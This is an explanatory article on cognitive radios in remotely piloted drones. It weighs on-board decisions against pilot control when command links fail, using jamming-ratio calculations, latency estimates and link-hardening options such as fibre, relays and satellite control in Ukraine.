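# Cognitive radios on drones and remote pilots: who should decide when communication fails

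## What the radio, the drone and the pilot each decide

A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. A remote pilot flies or supervises it from elsewhere over a radio path called the command link. When that link weakens, the video freezes and orders arrive late or not at all. The radio could then move to another channel, or the drone could climb or turn back. The pilot can order any of these if the order still gets through. The drone's own computer can also choose among them without waiting for the pilot, which is called an on-board decision. Some of these choices can be left to a cognitive radio, which senses its surroundings, changes its own settings in response and, in the stricter definitions, learns from the result. People disagree about how much to leave to the computer, and the sensible answer depends a good deal on the choice.

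*Unified Multi-domain Decision Making* (Young, 2012) describes a replay of test flights that Young watched at a drone laboratory. The drone flew repeated laps over a large field while sending and receiving packets of data. The radio performed badly over the same corner on every lap, but the drone's path and radio settings never changed. A pilot watching the radio's performance data, or a fairly simple program, would probably have noticed the pattern by the third lap and could have increased the transmitter's power before the corner or steered the drone around it.

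### How a command link fails

The uplink carries the pilot's orders to the drone, and the downlink carries video and status reports back. Cellular engineers use "downlink" for whatever a base station sends to a device, so a drone controlled through a phone network receives its orders on the cellular downlink. Krayani, Alam and colleagues, in *An Emergent Self-Awareness Module for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive UAV Radios*, cite mobile-network specifications under which commands need at most 100 kilobits per second but must arrive within about 50 milliseconds. Live video needs far more capacity but can tolerate losing some packets.

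The uplink and downlink can fail separately. A pilot who loses only the downlink can still send commands but cannot see what they do, while one who loses only the uplink can see the drone heading into danger but cannot intervene.

The simplest cause of a failed link is a hill or building between the antennas. A less obvious cause is multipath, in which copies of one signal bounce off the ground and nearby structures, arrive at slightly different moments and partly cancel each other, so reception can change greatly over a very short distance. Congestion from other users is another cause. Dias Santana, Cristo and Lucas Jaquie Castelo Branco (2021) point out in *Integrating Cognitive Radio with Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that drones have traditionally worked on frequencies fixed in their hardware, in unlicensed bands where they compete with phones, tablets, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Each lost packet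 has to be sent again, which drains the battery.

A jammer deliberately transmits radio energy so that a receiver cannot recover the signal meant for it. A drone is easy to jam because the clear line of sight that helps the pilot's signal also helps a jammer on the ground. Leon (2021), in *MANET, Adaptive Routing and Cognitive Radio for UAV Networks in Contested Environments*, warns that an operator can lose the whole aircraft and the technology inside it to electronic warfare, the military contest over radio signals. Krayani and colleagues model an attacker who goes further and sends the drone false commands to take over its course. They call this attacker a jammer too, but sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine is usually called spoofing, and the link may not seem to fail while it happens.

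The right response to a lost link depends on the cause. If a hill is blocking the signal, climbing a few metres may restore it. Changing channels may avoid congestion, but a jammer can follow the radio to the new channel.

### From software radio to cognitive radio

For most of the twentieth century a radio's hardware fixed what it could do, and the user chose among a few frequencies and types of modulation (the way a signal carries information). According to Young, researchers recognised in the late 1980s that software could perform the well-defined mathematical operations of a radio's mixers, filters and amplifiers. Joseph Mitola, an American engineer, named the result software radio. ITU (2009), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines a software-defined radio as one whose frequency range, modulation or output power software can set or alter. The definition does not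 specify who decides on these changes, so it could be a pilot choosing settings from a menu.

Mitola proposed the cognitive radio in Stockholm in 1998 and developed the idea in his doctoral dissertation there, *Cognitive Radio* (Mitola, 2000). He envisaged a pocket computer, not an aircraft radio, that would infer what its owner needed and choose a suitable network. He tested the idea on a prototype in a simulated environment. Mitola complained that existing phones had no usable description of themselves. A phone's equaliser, the component that corrects for echoes, holds information about how many echoes there are, but the phone could not report that number to the network on request. He therefore required a cognitive radio to be "self-aware", meaning that it should contain a model of its own parts and what they do. Krayani and colleagues apply the same standard to later designs and do not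 call a radio cognitive unless it has some model of this kind.

The radio runs a loop that Mitola called the cognition cycle. It first *observes*, taking in signals and sensor readings, including location. It then *orients* by working out how urgent each event is, *plans* by generating possible responses, *decides* among them, and *acts* by starting the processes that carry out the choice. Shorter versions of the cycle often leave out planning. Mitola built *learning* into all the phases. For instance, the radio might compare its present state with the expected one to find out how well a way of transmitting has worked.

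Some events skip stages of the cycle. An incoming message normally leads to a plan, but a power failure can trigger an action directly. Mitola's original design also cuts deliberation short after an unrecoverable loss of signal, which takes a path labelled "urgent". On that path, the radio stops parsing its input and puts its resources into searching for other channels.

In Mitola's design, the radio would do its heavier learning during idle "sleep" periods. It would refer anything it could not resolve then to its user, the network or a designer, in what he called a "prayer" period.

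When Mitola wrote an early magazine article, also titled *Cognitive Radio*, he was already working with DARPA, the US military's research agency, on battlefield radios that could detect and counter jamming. He cautioned in the article that handheld devices might need a decade to gain the necessary processing power. More modest working prototypes came sooner. According to Young, Rieser and colleagues built the first in 2004 and set up a video link between two radios, then switched on a jammer. The experimenters had barred the radios from changing frequency, so the radios adjusted power, modulation and error correction instead. When the jamming stopped and then resumed, they returned at once to the settings that had worked before. In 2021 Leon found that demonstrations of cognitive radio were widely available, but finished products were still less common than those for adaptive routing, in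 which a network picks the best path for its traffic.

### Does a cognitive radio have to learn?

Authorities disagree about what a cognitive radio is, including whether it must learn. The US communications regulator, the FCC, has defined it as a radio that can change its transmitter settings based on interaction with its environment, without requiring it to learn. The ITU's definition requires the system to obtain knowledge of its surroundings, its own state and the policies that apply to it, adjust itself autonomously, and learn from the results. The ITU approved that wording in September 2009 and lists the report that contains it, *Definitions of Software Defined Radio (SDR) and Cognitive Radio System (CRS)*, as in force. Young also includes learning, as does the European standards body ETSI, according to Dias Santana and colleagues. Leon uses the term more narrowly, for the ability of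 a network of radios to sense which channel is best and move there. Moving in this way is called dynamic spectrum access, which means using whichever permitted frequencies are free at that moment instead of a fixed assignment.

Mitola can be cited on either side. He wanted learning throughout, but his table of nine capability levels, numbered 0 to 8, puts the goal-driven choice of a frequency band at level 1 and requires machine learning only at levels 6 to 8. The SDR Forum, the industry's own body, did not settle the matter either. Its *SDRF Cognitive Definitions* has a separate entry for "adaptive radio", which monitors its own performance and varies its settings to improve it. Such a radio would come close to passing the FCC's test for a cognitive one. In a later working document, the Forum gave several versions of some definitions because normal industry usage had drifted from the logical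 one. Now called the Wireless Innovation Forum, it concedes in *Cognitive Radio* that the term has several meanings.

The distinction matters because a radio that learns is harder to vouch for. A radio with fixed rules always responds the same way to the same conditions, so a tester can work through them. A radio that learns may respond differently next month, and what it has learned may stop being true. In Mitola's example, a radio has learned to use a low data rate near a football stadium, where reflections spoil the signal. Then the stadium is renovated and the reflections change. If the radio always uses the low rate there, it will never discover that the high rate now works. The network could advise it, but only if a few users had tried the higher rate anyway. A drone that had learned to avoid Young's bad corner would have the same problem. Results from one kind of radio are therefore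 weak evidence about the other, even when both are called "cognitive".

### Hopping, autopilots and target tracking

Three other technologies come up in the same debates, and arguments about them often end up attached to cognitive radio.

Preset frequency hopping is decades older than cognitive radio. In 1942 the actress Hedy Lamarr and George Antheil received a patent for a secret radio-control system in which player-piano rolls kept the transmitter and receiver jumping between frequencies together. The rolls fixed the sequence in advance, so the radios jumped whether or not anyone was jamming them. Young's suggestion that this may have been one of the first cognitive communication systems therefore seems too generous. Hopping makes a signal harder to jam, but a radio that only hops senses nothing and so doesn't meet even the FCC's undemanding definition of cognitive radio.

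An autopilot can hold an aircraft's height and heading and follow a planned route even with the command link switched off. A cognitive radio controls how the signal travels. A designer can connect the two, as Young did by putting radio and motion under one controller, but many drones have an autopilot and no cognitive radio.

On-board target tracking is software that keeps a drone flying toward an object a person has already selected, even if the link drops. Because the drone doesn't need the link for the last part of the flight, its success under heavy jamming is not evidence that cognitive radios resist jamming. Objections to a weapon that finishes its attack without a person also do not by themselves apply to a radio that changes channel.

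### Four decisions and three kinds of human involvement

Four decisions can arise as a link fails. In rough order of consequence they are:

1. **Radio settings:** which channel, how much power, what modulation and data rate. A bad choice usually means a worse link for a moment, though it can also disturb other users. Dias Santana and colleagues note that a cognitive radio borrowing a licensed band must leave when the licence holder starts to transmit.
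2. **Route:** whether to climb over the hill, go around the bad corner or turn back. Mistakes here cost time and battery, and may bring the drone near people or other aircraft.
3. **Behaviour after the link is lost:** whether to hover, land, fly home or carry on. This is lost-link behaviour, and the pilot cannot correct it until the link returns.
4. **Continuing toward a target:** for an unarmed drone this may mean following a vehicle with a camera. For an armed one it may mean killing someone, which nobody can undo.

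This order usually holds, but there are exceptions. A radio that changes channel at the wrong time can cause the loss of an aircraft, while a drone that lands itself in an empty field harms no one.

A person can be involved in any of these decisions in one of three ways. The person may *decide*, so that nothing happens until the pilot gives the order, though the computer can still advise. Mitola imagined a device that tells its user it cannot send a file both quickly and cheaply, explains why, and sends it when the user says the cost does not matter. The person may instead *supervise with a veto*, so that the computer acts unless the pilot stops it. Or the person may *set limits beforehand*, such as a list of permitted channels, a maximum power or a boundary on the map, and leave the computer free to act within them. The FCC describes radios of this last kind, which change their own frequency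 and power under a "policy-based" set of rules.

A pilot can veto the computer's decisions only while the command link works. The pilot needs the downlink to see what the drone's computer is about to do and the uplink to forbid it. If the uplink fails, the computer cannot tell whether the pilot agrees or is trying to stop it, so someone has to choose before take-off whether silence counts as consent or refusal. That choice is a limit set in advance, and it replaces the veto when the link fails. A system that offers only a veto leaves open what the drone may do without the link, which is the hardest case.

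In the model by Krayani and colleagues, the drone receives a block of commands every 50 milliseconds, and no pilot can approve changes to radio settings that quickly. The choice also does not always belong to one aircraft, because a change of channel works only if the other end changes too. In the mesh networks that Leon describes, radios relay traffic for one another without a central station, and the whole network settles on the new frequency.

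### The case for each side

The case for deciding on board is that the drone's computer can still act when the link fails, even if the pilot has better judgement. It can measure interference at the drone's own antenna and respond before the pilot notices a problem. Dias Santana and colleagues argue that a cognitive radio does not need to recognise an attack, because it treats a jammed channel as busy and moves to another. They add that the jammer then needs more sophisticated equipment to find the new channel and follow. This works only while a clear channel is available, but supporters can answer that waiting for orders the drone cannot receive is also a policy, and often a worse one.

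The case for letting the pilot decide is that the pilot knows what the flight is for, while a radio only measures signals. Finding the best channel is of little use if the drone should have abandoned the flight, and Mitola himself allowed that people change their minds for reasons no sensor picks up. An enemy can also manipulate what the drone measures. Krayani and colleagues, who favour cognitive radios, warn that an attack can make one learn the wrong behaviour and take mistaken actions. Software trusted to pick a channel also tends to become a candidate for picking a route, and then for finishing an attack. On this view, engineers should concentrate on keeping the pilot connected. If the link still fails, the drone should do something simple that the pilot chose before take-off, so that everyone nearby can predict it and a particular person is responsible for it.

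## Comparing what the drone knows with what the pilot knows

The case for deciding on board assumes that the drone's computer gets better information about the radio trouble than the pilot does, and gets it sooner. Both assumptions are partly true. How much better the information is depends on where the jammer is, because the same jammer can block reception at one end of a link and barely affect the other.

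### One jammer, two receivers

Jamming affects receivers, not transmitters. An attacker must get enough power to the drone to block the pilot's orders, or to the ground station to block the video. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from a textbook on electronic warfare, adds that this holds even when each end has a combined transmitter and receiver, so blocking both directions requires enough jamming power at both ends.

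Engineers measure the effect by the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, which is the jammer's power at the receiver divided by the wanted signal's power there. In free space a transmission spreads out like the surface of a growing sphere, so its power falls with the square of the distance. The full equation in RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* also includes the gain of each antenna, meaning how strongly it favours a particular direction. If all the gains are equal and nothing else weakens either signal, the gains cancel and leave:

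**J/S = (jammer power ÷ sender power) × (sender distance ÷ jammer distance)²**

Both distances are measured to the receiver under attack. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means ten times as much power and 20 dB means a hundred times as much.

Suppose a pilot, a drone and a jammer are on one straight line. The drone is 10 km from the pilot, and the jammer is 2 km beyond the drone, or 12 km from the pilot. The pilot and the drone each transmit 1 watt, and the jammer transmits 10 watts on whichever channel it attacks.

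- **At the drone:** (10 ÷ 1) × (10 ÷ 2)² = 250, or 24 dB.
- **At the pilot's receiver:** (10 ÷ 1) × (10 ÷ 12)² ≈ 7, or 8.4 dB.

Suppose the radios can tolerate 10 dB of jamming. K-State Libraries' *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a chapter for students of drone design, calls this tolerance the anti-jam margin. Suppose also that the pilot still sees the video but cannot command the drone.

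With these numbers, the uplink fails once the drone is more than 6 km from the pilot, halfway to the jammer, while the downlink works all the way to the jammer. Flying back 4 km or raising the pilot's transmitter from 1 watt to 25 watts would restore the pilot's control. The drone's computer cannot raise the transmitter's power, however well it measures the jamming.

The same student chapter describes jamming as a concern only for the uplink, on the grounds that a drone with a pre-programmed flight can finish its mission without orders. It then explains that an operator who loses the downlink can no longer adjust the flight, which seems to undercut the first point. If the flight is meant to provide live video, losing the downlink may be worse than losing the uplink.

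If the jammer is instead 2 km behind the pilot, with the drone still 10 km away on the other side, the results reverse, and the pilot's screen goes blank while the drone receives every order. The drone's computer, relying on its own antenna, would report a usable channel.

Wi-Fi has a similar difficulty, called the hidden-node problem. *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (Pirayesh and Zeng, 2021) describes two devices that can each reach an access point but cannot hear each other. When both find the channel idle and transmit, their packets collide at the access point. A device that senses the channel only from its own location can therefore miss interference at the receiver.

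### How large the gap is outside the formula

Even without an attacker, a drone tends to receive more interference than its pilot does, because its height gives it a clear view of more transmitters. In *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links*, Lee, Maeng and colleagues (2025) floated a helikite, a cross between a balloon and a kite, over a university campus in North Carolina during a festival. The helikite carried a software-defined radio that swept the spectrum from 87 MHz to 6 GHz. In some cellular bands the signals grew much stronger with height, and the weakest and strongest readings differed by nearly 30 dB. In another band they differed by only about 6 dB. The team took measurements only from the helikite, so the comparison with a controller on the ground is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result.

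A second paper from the same group, *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025), cites earlier measurements of how quickly signals fade with distance. The path-loss exponent was 2.51 from ground to air and 2.32 from air to ground, compared with 2 in free space. If the pilot's signal and the jammer's both faded at the ground-to-air rate, J/S at the drone in the worked example would rise from 24 dB to about 27.5 dB. Hills or buildings would usually stand between the pilot and a jammer on the ground 12 km away. The free-space formula therefore probably understates the difference in J/S between the drone and the pilot.

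However, the pilot may not always keep the video. Many radios expect the receiver to acknowledge each block of data, and acknowledgements for the downlink travel on the uplink. Lee and colleagues simulated this for LTE and 5G, two generations of mobile-phone technology, counting a block as undelivered if its acknowledgement went missing. An uplink 5 dB worse than the downlink reduced throughput only slightly. At 10 and 15 dB the loss was noticeable, though smaller for 5G than for LTE.

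In the worked example the uplink is 15.6 dB worse, so a pilot using such a system could lose much of the video as well as control. A pilot who has lost control still gets the full video only if the downlink can run without replies.

If the downlink survives, the drone can send its interference readings to the pilot, who then has everything the drone's computer has measured as well as their own knowledge. The case for an on-board decision is still strong, because the pilot has more information but cannot act on it.

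### How long a decision takes from the ground

The claim that the drone's computer has its information sooner can be quantified by adding up the delays. For collision avoidance, a NASA (2016) briefing adds the pilot's response time, the time for any negotiation with air traffic control, the link delay and the time the aircraft takes to manoeuvre. For a radio problem, the main delays come from sending the drone's report to the pilot, waiting for the pilot's decision and sending the order back.

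Travel time hardly matters over a direct radio path, since a signal covers 10 km in about 33 millionths of a second. The equipment at each end adds a longer delay. Mobile-network specifications allow 50 milliseconds for a command, which is a cautious estimate of the delay.

Thirtyacre's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds for satellite control, taken from a 2005 Dutch report. The lower figure is close to the physical limit for geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up, because a signal needs roughly 0.24 seconds to travel up and back. Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues (2022) tested how delay affects a remote pilot's conversations with air traffic control, using estimates of 0.9 seconds for satellite links and 2 seconds for long ones. These are voice delays, but they fall in a similar range.

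James Poss, a retired US Air Force general quoted by K-State Libraries, gave a much higher figure. He said pilots of the Predator, a large military drone, routinely dealt with delays of five to eight seconds because of encryption and satellite relay. He did not say how much of the delay each caused, and his figure is hard to reconcile with Thirtyacre's, so it is best treated as a bad case.

The pilot's response time is even less certain. In a NASA flight test of collision alerts, pilots waited 3 seconds after an urgent warning before turning, and 8 seconds after a less urgent one. NASA set those waits in advance as planning assumptions about how long a pilot needs, so they are not measured reaction times.

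| Control path | Report down | Pilot decides | Order up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | up to 0.05 s | 3–8 s | up to 0.05 s | about 3–8 s |
| Satellite, Thirtyacre's lower figure | 0.25 s | 3–8 s | 0.25 s | 3.5–8.5 s |
| Satellite, Thirtyacre's upper figure | 1 s | 3–8 s | 1 s | 5–10 s |
| Satellite, Poss's figure, if it covers both directions | 5–8 s for both directions | 3–8 s | – | 8–16 s |

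In the first three rows the pilot accounts for most of the total, so a faster link can shorten only the smaller part. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9A drone, flew one in December 2022 using low-orbit satellites for the control link. SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023) reports the company's claim of significantly lower delay but gives no figure. On Thirtyacre's numbers, even a satellite link with no delay would save at most two seconds.

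These times are rough estimates. A pilot already watching a signal meter, with a finger on the channel switch, might well take less than three seconds. The drone's computer also needs time to confirm that something is wrong. If commands arrive every 50 milliseconds and the software waits until ten are missing, confirmation takes half a second.

### Which radio problems change faster than that

Multipath changes far faster. At 2.4 GHz a radio wave is about 12.5 cm long, and a strong and a weak spot can lie half that distance apart. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses the gap in about three milliseconds. No pilot could react that quickly, and the drone often doesn't need to make a decision either, because error correction and repeated packets can recover data lost in very short fades.

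Some jammers also change too quickly for a pilot to keep up. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, describe sweep jamming, which scans repeatedly across the frequencies a drone might use. They add that an enemy jammer may be on a moving drone and may change its power, direction and tactics. If a pilot takes five seconds to choose a new channel, the jamming may have changed by then.

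Other problems leave the pilot plenty of time to think. A drone flying at 20 metres per second spends 20 seconds behind a ridge 400 metres wide. A jammer that transmits constantly on one frequency will still be transmitting after the pilot has considered what to do. At the North Carolina festival, signals in one Wi-Fi band varied more during the helikite's second ascent, nearly three hours after the start. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the larger crowd. Young's bad corner came at the same point on every lap.

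The harm a delay does also depends on the task. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with different delays between their controls and the aircraft. He scored their position relative to the opponent from −1 (directly in front of it) to 1 (directly behind and pointing at it). A total delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 in fights that began at high speed. With delays of 0.75 seconds or more, the pilots had trouble controlling their airspeed.

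That is good evidence against flying a dogfight by satellite, but much weaker evidence about changing a channel, which doesn't require a stream of fine corrections. Brodņevs and Kutins (2021), in *Requirements of End-to-End Delays in Remote Control Channel*, pointed out that nobody had set a limit on the delay allowed when a pilot flies an aircraft directly from the ground. Without a limit, nobody could say for certain whether a particular mobile or satellite network was fast enough.

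### What the drone's sensors cannot pick up

A drone's radio can detect other transmitters but not radios that are only listening, because those give out almost no signal. The drone's computer might therefore find a quiet channel and start transmitting on it while a friendly unit is listening there for a faint message. The pilot, or someone the pilot can ask, may know about that unit.

*Coordinated UAV Beamforming and Control* (2025) deals with a more severe version of this problem, in which the drone itself carries a jammer. Jamming a target can also jam friendly bases unless they are far away from it. The proposed design uses two antennas and adjusts their signals, the drone's position and its orientation so that the transmissions cancel out in the direction of friendly radios. The controller needs the directions of those radios, which must come from another source if the radios are silent.

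The pilot may also have intelligence about the enemy that the drone lacks. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* advises units to communicate on the frequencies that the enemy in the area is least able to locate, intercept or jam. A spectrum sensor shows which frequencies the enemy is transmitting on now but not which ones it is listening to, so the quietest channel may be the one that enemy direction finders cover best.

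With several drones, each radio also needs to allow for what the others are about to do. *Cognitive Communications Protocols for SATCOM* (Jayaweera, 2017), a report for the US Air Force, notes that every radio under attack will try to avoid both the jammer and its neighbours' transmissions. If they all sense the same free channel and move there at once, they will interfere with one another, even though each acted sensibly on its own measurements. A pilot who can see the whole group could assign the channels, but only if there is time and the orders get through.

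According to a NASA (2016) white paper, the traffic display on the ground is expected to be a remote pilot's main source of information for keeping clear of other aircraft, because the pilot has no window to look out of. The pilot can also ask air traffic control for a clearance, which no sensor can supply. But any part of the display that relies on sensors aboard the drone will go out of date when the downlink fails. The drone may then have the better picture of nearby aircraft, while the pilot still has the better idea of which others are due to arrive.

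Remote pilots have never had a very good view of a drone's surroundings. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, a 1999 summary of Dutch studies, lists the handicaps of working through a remote camera, including pictures that refresh slowly, arrive late and show only a zoomed-in patch. Better displays made up for some of these handicaps but not all. Cameras have improved since, but a pilot looking through one still sees only what it points at, so the person on the ground doesn't always have the wider view.

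The pilot's advantage is clearest in knowing the purpose of the flight. If a drone is searching for a lost walker who turns up at home, the pilot hears of it by telephone. Nothing changes at the drone, so its computer may keep draining the battery or crowding a shared channel to maintain a link that nobody needs any more.

### How one receiver can mistake the cause

The drone's measurements can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Packets stop arriving when a jammer switches on, but they also stop when a hill blocks the path, an antenna connector works loose, or the drone banks and blocks the signal with its own body. Yang and colleagues note that in a dense swarm it is hard to tell interference between the drones from an enemy's attack.

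A receiver can narrow down the cause of a failed link by comparing total received power with packet loss. If the power is high and packets are failing, something else is probably transmitting. If both the power and the packet count have dropped, a hill or a fault is more likely. The comparison doesn't show whether the other transmitter is hostile, so a report of "jamming" based on this evidence alone is a guess about intent. It also can't distinguish a loose connector from a hill.

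If the drone's computer mistakes a hill blocking the signal for a jammer, it may search many channels without restoring the link. It may also climb needlessly if it mistakes a broken antenna for a hill.

If the ground station receives normal signals from other drones in the same area, this drone is more likely to have a fault on board. The pilot might also know that the antenna was repaired that morning, or that a friendly jammer was due to start at noon. But the pilot can be misled too, because a frozen picture looks the same whether the downlink has failed or the drone has crashed.

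### Which knowledge is local

The drone directly observes the interference at its antenna, whether orders are arriving, and how both change as it moves, while the pilot's ground station observes its own reception. Each end can send its readings to the other while the link works. Readings that are a second old are still good for a hill or a steady jammer, but they are useless for multipath, which changes too quickly. The receiver that needs the fastest radio adjustments therefore has to make them itself.

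Information about the positions of friendly receivers, the enemy's abilities, airspace clearances and the purpose of the flight originates with neither the drone nor the pilot. The pilot usually gets it from other people. The pilot can load some of it into the drone before take-off, for instance as a list of frequencies to avoid, and the drone's computer can then apply the list without a link. That weakens the case for having the pilot control every channel change. But a friendly unit may move to a new frequency an hour later, making the list wrong in a way the drone's sensors won't detect. If the uplink has failed by then, the pilot may know about the change but be unable to update the drone.

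## Keeping the pilot connected by cable, satellite or relay

Engineers can also leave the decisions with the pilot and make the command link harder to break. This avoids having to find out whether software would decide well. Options include a cable, a better-aimed antenna, a relay, a less-jammed frequency and a satellite. Each removes some causes of failure and introduces others.

### A cable paid out in flight

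The surest way to avoid radio jamming is to control the drone by cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a spool of glass fibre as it flies, and light in the fibre carries commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, describes Ukraine's short-range drones as mostly radio-controlled, with some controlled by fibre.

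The drone carries the spool so that the fibre can settle on the ground instead of dragging along it. The drone must therefore lift the whole length at take-off. Standard telecommunications fibre is a glass thread 0.125 mm thick, or 0.25 mm with its plastic coating. At ordinary densities of glass and plastic, a kilometre weighs about 70 grams, so 10 km weighs 0.7 kg and 20 km weighs 1.4 kg, before counting the spool. A drone able to lift 3 kg would use almost half of that capacity for 20 km of fibre, leaving less for a camera, a spare battery or a warhead. The light signal is still readable after 20 km, so weight usually limits the range before signal loss does.

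The drone cannot wind the fibre back in, so it has to keep unspooling more on the way home. A 20 km spool therefore allows a trip of at most 10 km each way. Fibre suits a drone on a one-way attack better than one that surveys crops.

The fibre trails behind the drone across trees, fences and roads. A branch, a passing vehicle or the drone's own propeller can cut it, particularly if the drone circles or doubles back. A radio link often gets worse before it fails, but a snapped fibre immediately cuts both the uplink and the downlink. Unless the drone also carries a radio, the pilot cannot reconnect.

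### Aiming the signal

A directional antenna concentrates a transmission in one direction. In the earlier example of a drone 10 km from its pilot, with a jammer 2 km beyond the drone, the pilot needed 25 times the transmitter power to restore the uplink. An antenna with 25 times the gain, or 14 dB more, has the same effect at the drone while the transmitter stays at 1 watt. However, many spectrum rules cap the power in the beam, so a directional antenna doesn't always avoid a legal limit.

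Someone or something also has to keep the antenna pointed at the drone. A beam with a gain of 25 is roughly 35 degrees wide, so a person can track a distant drone by hand, but not easily one passing overhead. A directional antenna on the drone can favour signals from the pilot's direction and reject much of the jammer's power, but it needs re-aiming whenever the drone turns.

Aiming the pilot's antenna at the drone helps the downlink only if the jammer is in a different direction. In the example, the drone and the jammer are in the same direction, so the antenna strengthens both signals.

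### Relays and mesh networks

A relay receives a signal and sends it on. A relay drone hovering above a ridge can have a line of sight to both the pilot and a drone in the valley beyond, so the ridge does not block their connection as long as the relay stays up.

Jamming is harder to overcome with relays. With the powers and the tolerance in the worked example, a receiver can pick up a sender only if the sender is no farther away than the jammer. A relay can therefore be at most 6 km from the pilot, halfway to the jammer. From there it can reach a receiver at 9 km, halfway between the relay and the jammer, but not the drone at 10 km. A second relay at 9 km would reach the drone. Each new relay gains half as much ground as the one before it, and each is another aircraft to buy, launch and recover, with its own command link that could be lost. Relays can reach farther if they use different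 frequencies, because the jammer then has to divide its power.

A mesh network chooses its own relays. Leon describes how it adds radios to its routing tables as they come into range and removes them as they leave. The software picks a path based on each link's quality and spare capacity, and can send traffic around a radio that is under attack. It can also put commands ahead of video when there isn't room for both.

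Nobody approves each choice of path through a mesh network. Even a pilot who objects to all on-board decisions relies on many of them when flying over such a network. These choices are easy to accept because they don't change the pilot's orders, and a bad path shows up as delay or lost packets.

Leon's account relies partly on manufacturers. One of them, Persistent Systems, claims that its network gets stronger with each additional radio. Extra radios do provide more routes around a failure. But if they all share one channel, a relay usually cannot receive and transmit at once, so sending video over two hops takes about twice as much airtime as over one. Mint reports that the equipment for Ukrainian drone meshes is expensive and that the video often lags badly. Some pilots instead use mobile-phone networks, where existing masts act as relays, but these networks cover only some areas and are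 easier for Russian forces to jam.

### Moving to less-jammed frequencies

A jammer's amplifier and antenna work only over certain bands, so a pilot can sometimes avoid jamming by fitting a radio that works outside them. Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret, whose unit jams Russian drones. He says that pilots on both sides have moved their video to higher frequencies, some of which his equipment cannot detect or jam. Catching up can be slow. He waited ten or eleven months for one order of twelve units that depended on American chips, when he needed about 150.

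Automatic channel selection can search only the bands that the radio already covers, so a person makes this kind of move in a workshop before the flight.

Moving to a higher frequency reduces range. If the antennas have the same gain, received power falls with the square of the frequency. Going from 2.4 GHz to 5.8 GHz leaves about a sixth of the power and cuts the free-space range by more than half. Higher-frequency signals also bend less around hills and lose more power in foliage, so a pilot who switches to avoid a jammer may still lose contact when the drone flies behind trees.

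It is also hard to know how long a new band will stay clear. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted in the same article, says any advantage is temporary. Secret's unit, for example, can lose overnight its ability to bring down a type of drone.

### Control by satellite

A satellite link avoids most obstacles on the ground. A terminal on the drone transmits to a satellite, which passes the signal to a ground station. Ordinary networks then carry it to the pilot, who can be hundreds of kilometres away. Because the terminal's antenna points at the sky, it picks up relatively little power from a jammer below.

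Ukraine depends heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and on Starshield, its version for governments and armed forces, which Ukraine gets through the United States. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024) reported that 3,000 terminals were under Pentagon contracts. In the summer of 2026 Ukraine sometimes launched more than 50 satellite-controlled strike drones in a day, on missions of 50 to 200 km, according to a Kyiv Post correspondent cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). An optical fibre long enough for a 200 km flight would weigh about 14 kg.

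Buyers of satellite links have limited control over the price. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* relays a Reuters report that the cost of connecting one American attack drone rose from $5,000 to $25,000 a month when SpaceX required a switch to Starshield. The Pentagon has disputed the report.

The ground stations are vulnerable too. Infokava's *Zelensky* (2026) describes a report in the German newspaper Bild about arson at a Starlink station in Poland in September 2026 and at antennas in Bulgaria in October. Bild cited a confidential German intelligence document that blamed Russia, which denies sabotage in Europe.

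### The Starshield speed cap

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield links in Ukraine began to cut out on equipment moving faster than about 100 miles (161 km) an hour. Full service returned on 24 October. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, quote the Ukrainian defence minister as reporting stable connections above 400 km/h. On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the speed limit was back along the whole front line and over Russian-occupied territory.

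That day Ravid (2026) quoted an unnamed Ukrainian official on three days of worsening problems in the Axios report *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*. The official described "10% limitations" on the first day and 50% on the second, and said that "today 100% of the missions fail". SpaceX told Axios, "This is false. No changes have been made", a reply also quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Starshield restrictions cause all Ukrainian drone-interception missions to fail*.

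The official did not specify which missions. Interfax-Ukraine took the figure to include attempts to intercept Russian drones, which is believable for the fastest targets. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, attack drones of Iranian design, can exceed 400 km/h. An interceptor limited to 161 km/h can reach one only if it starts ahead of it, within about 24 degrees of its line of flight.

The 100% figure is not true of all drone missions. Vladyslav Oliinyk, a Ukrainian officer, told the Wall Street Journal that his pilots had disabled a Russian armoured vehicle while flying slowly to keep their connection, but that "some missions" had become impossible. Two military sources in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* said that some strikes had suffered extremely high losses and others had been cancelled. TechRadar reports that the speed cap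 barely affected fixed terminals or short-range drones flown by ordinary radio.

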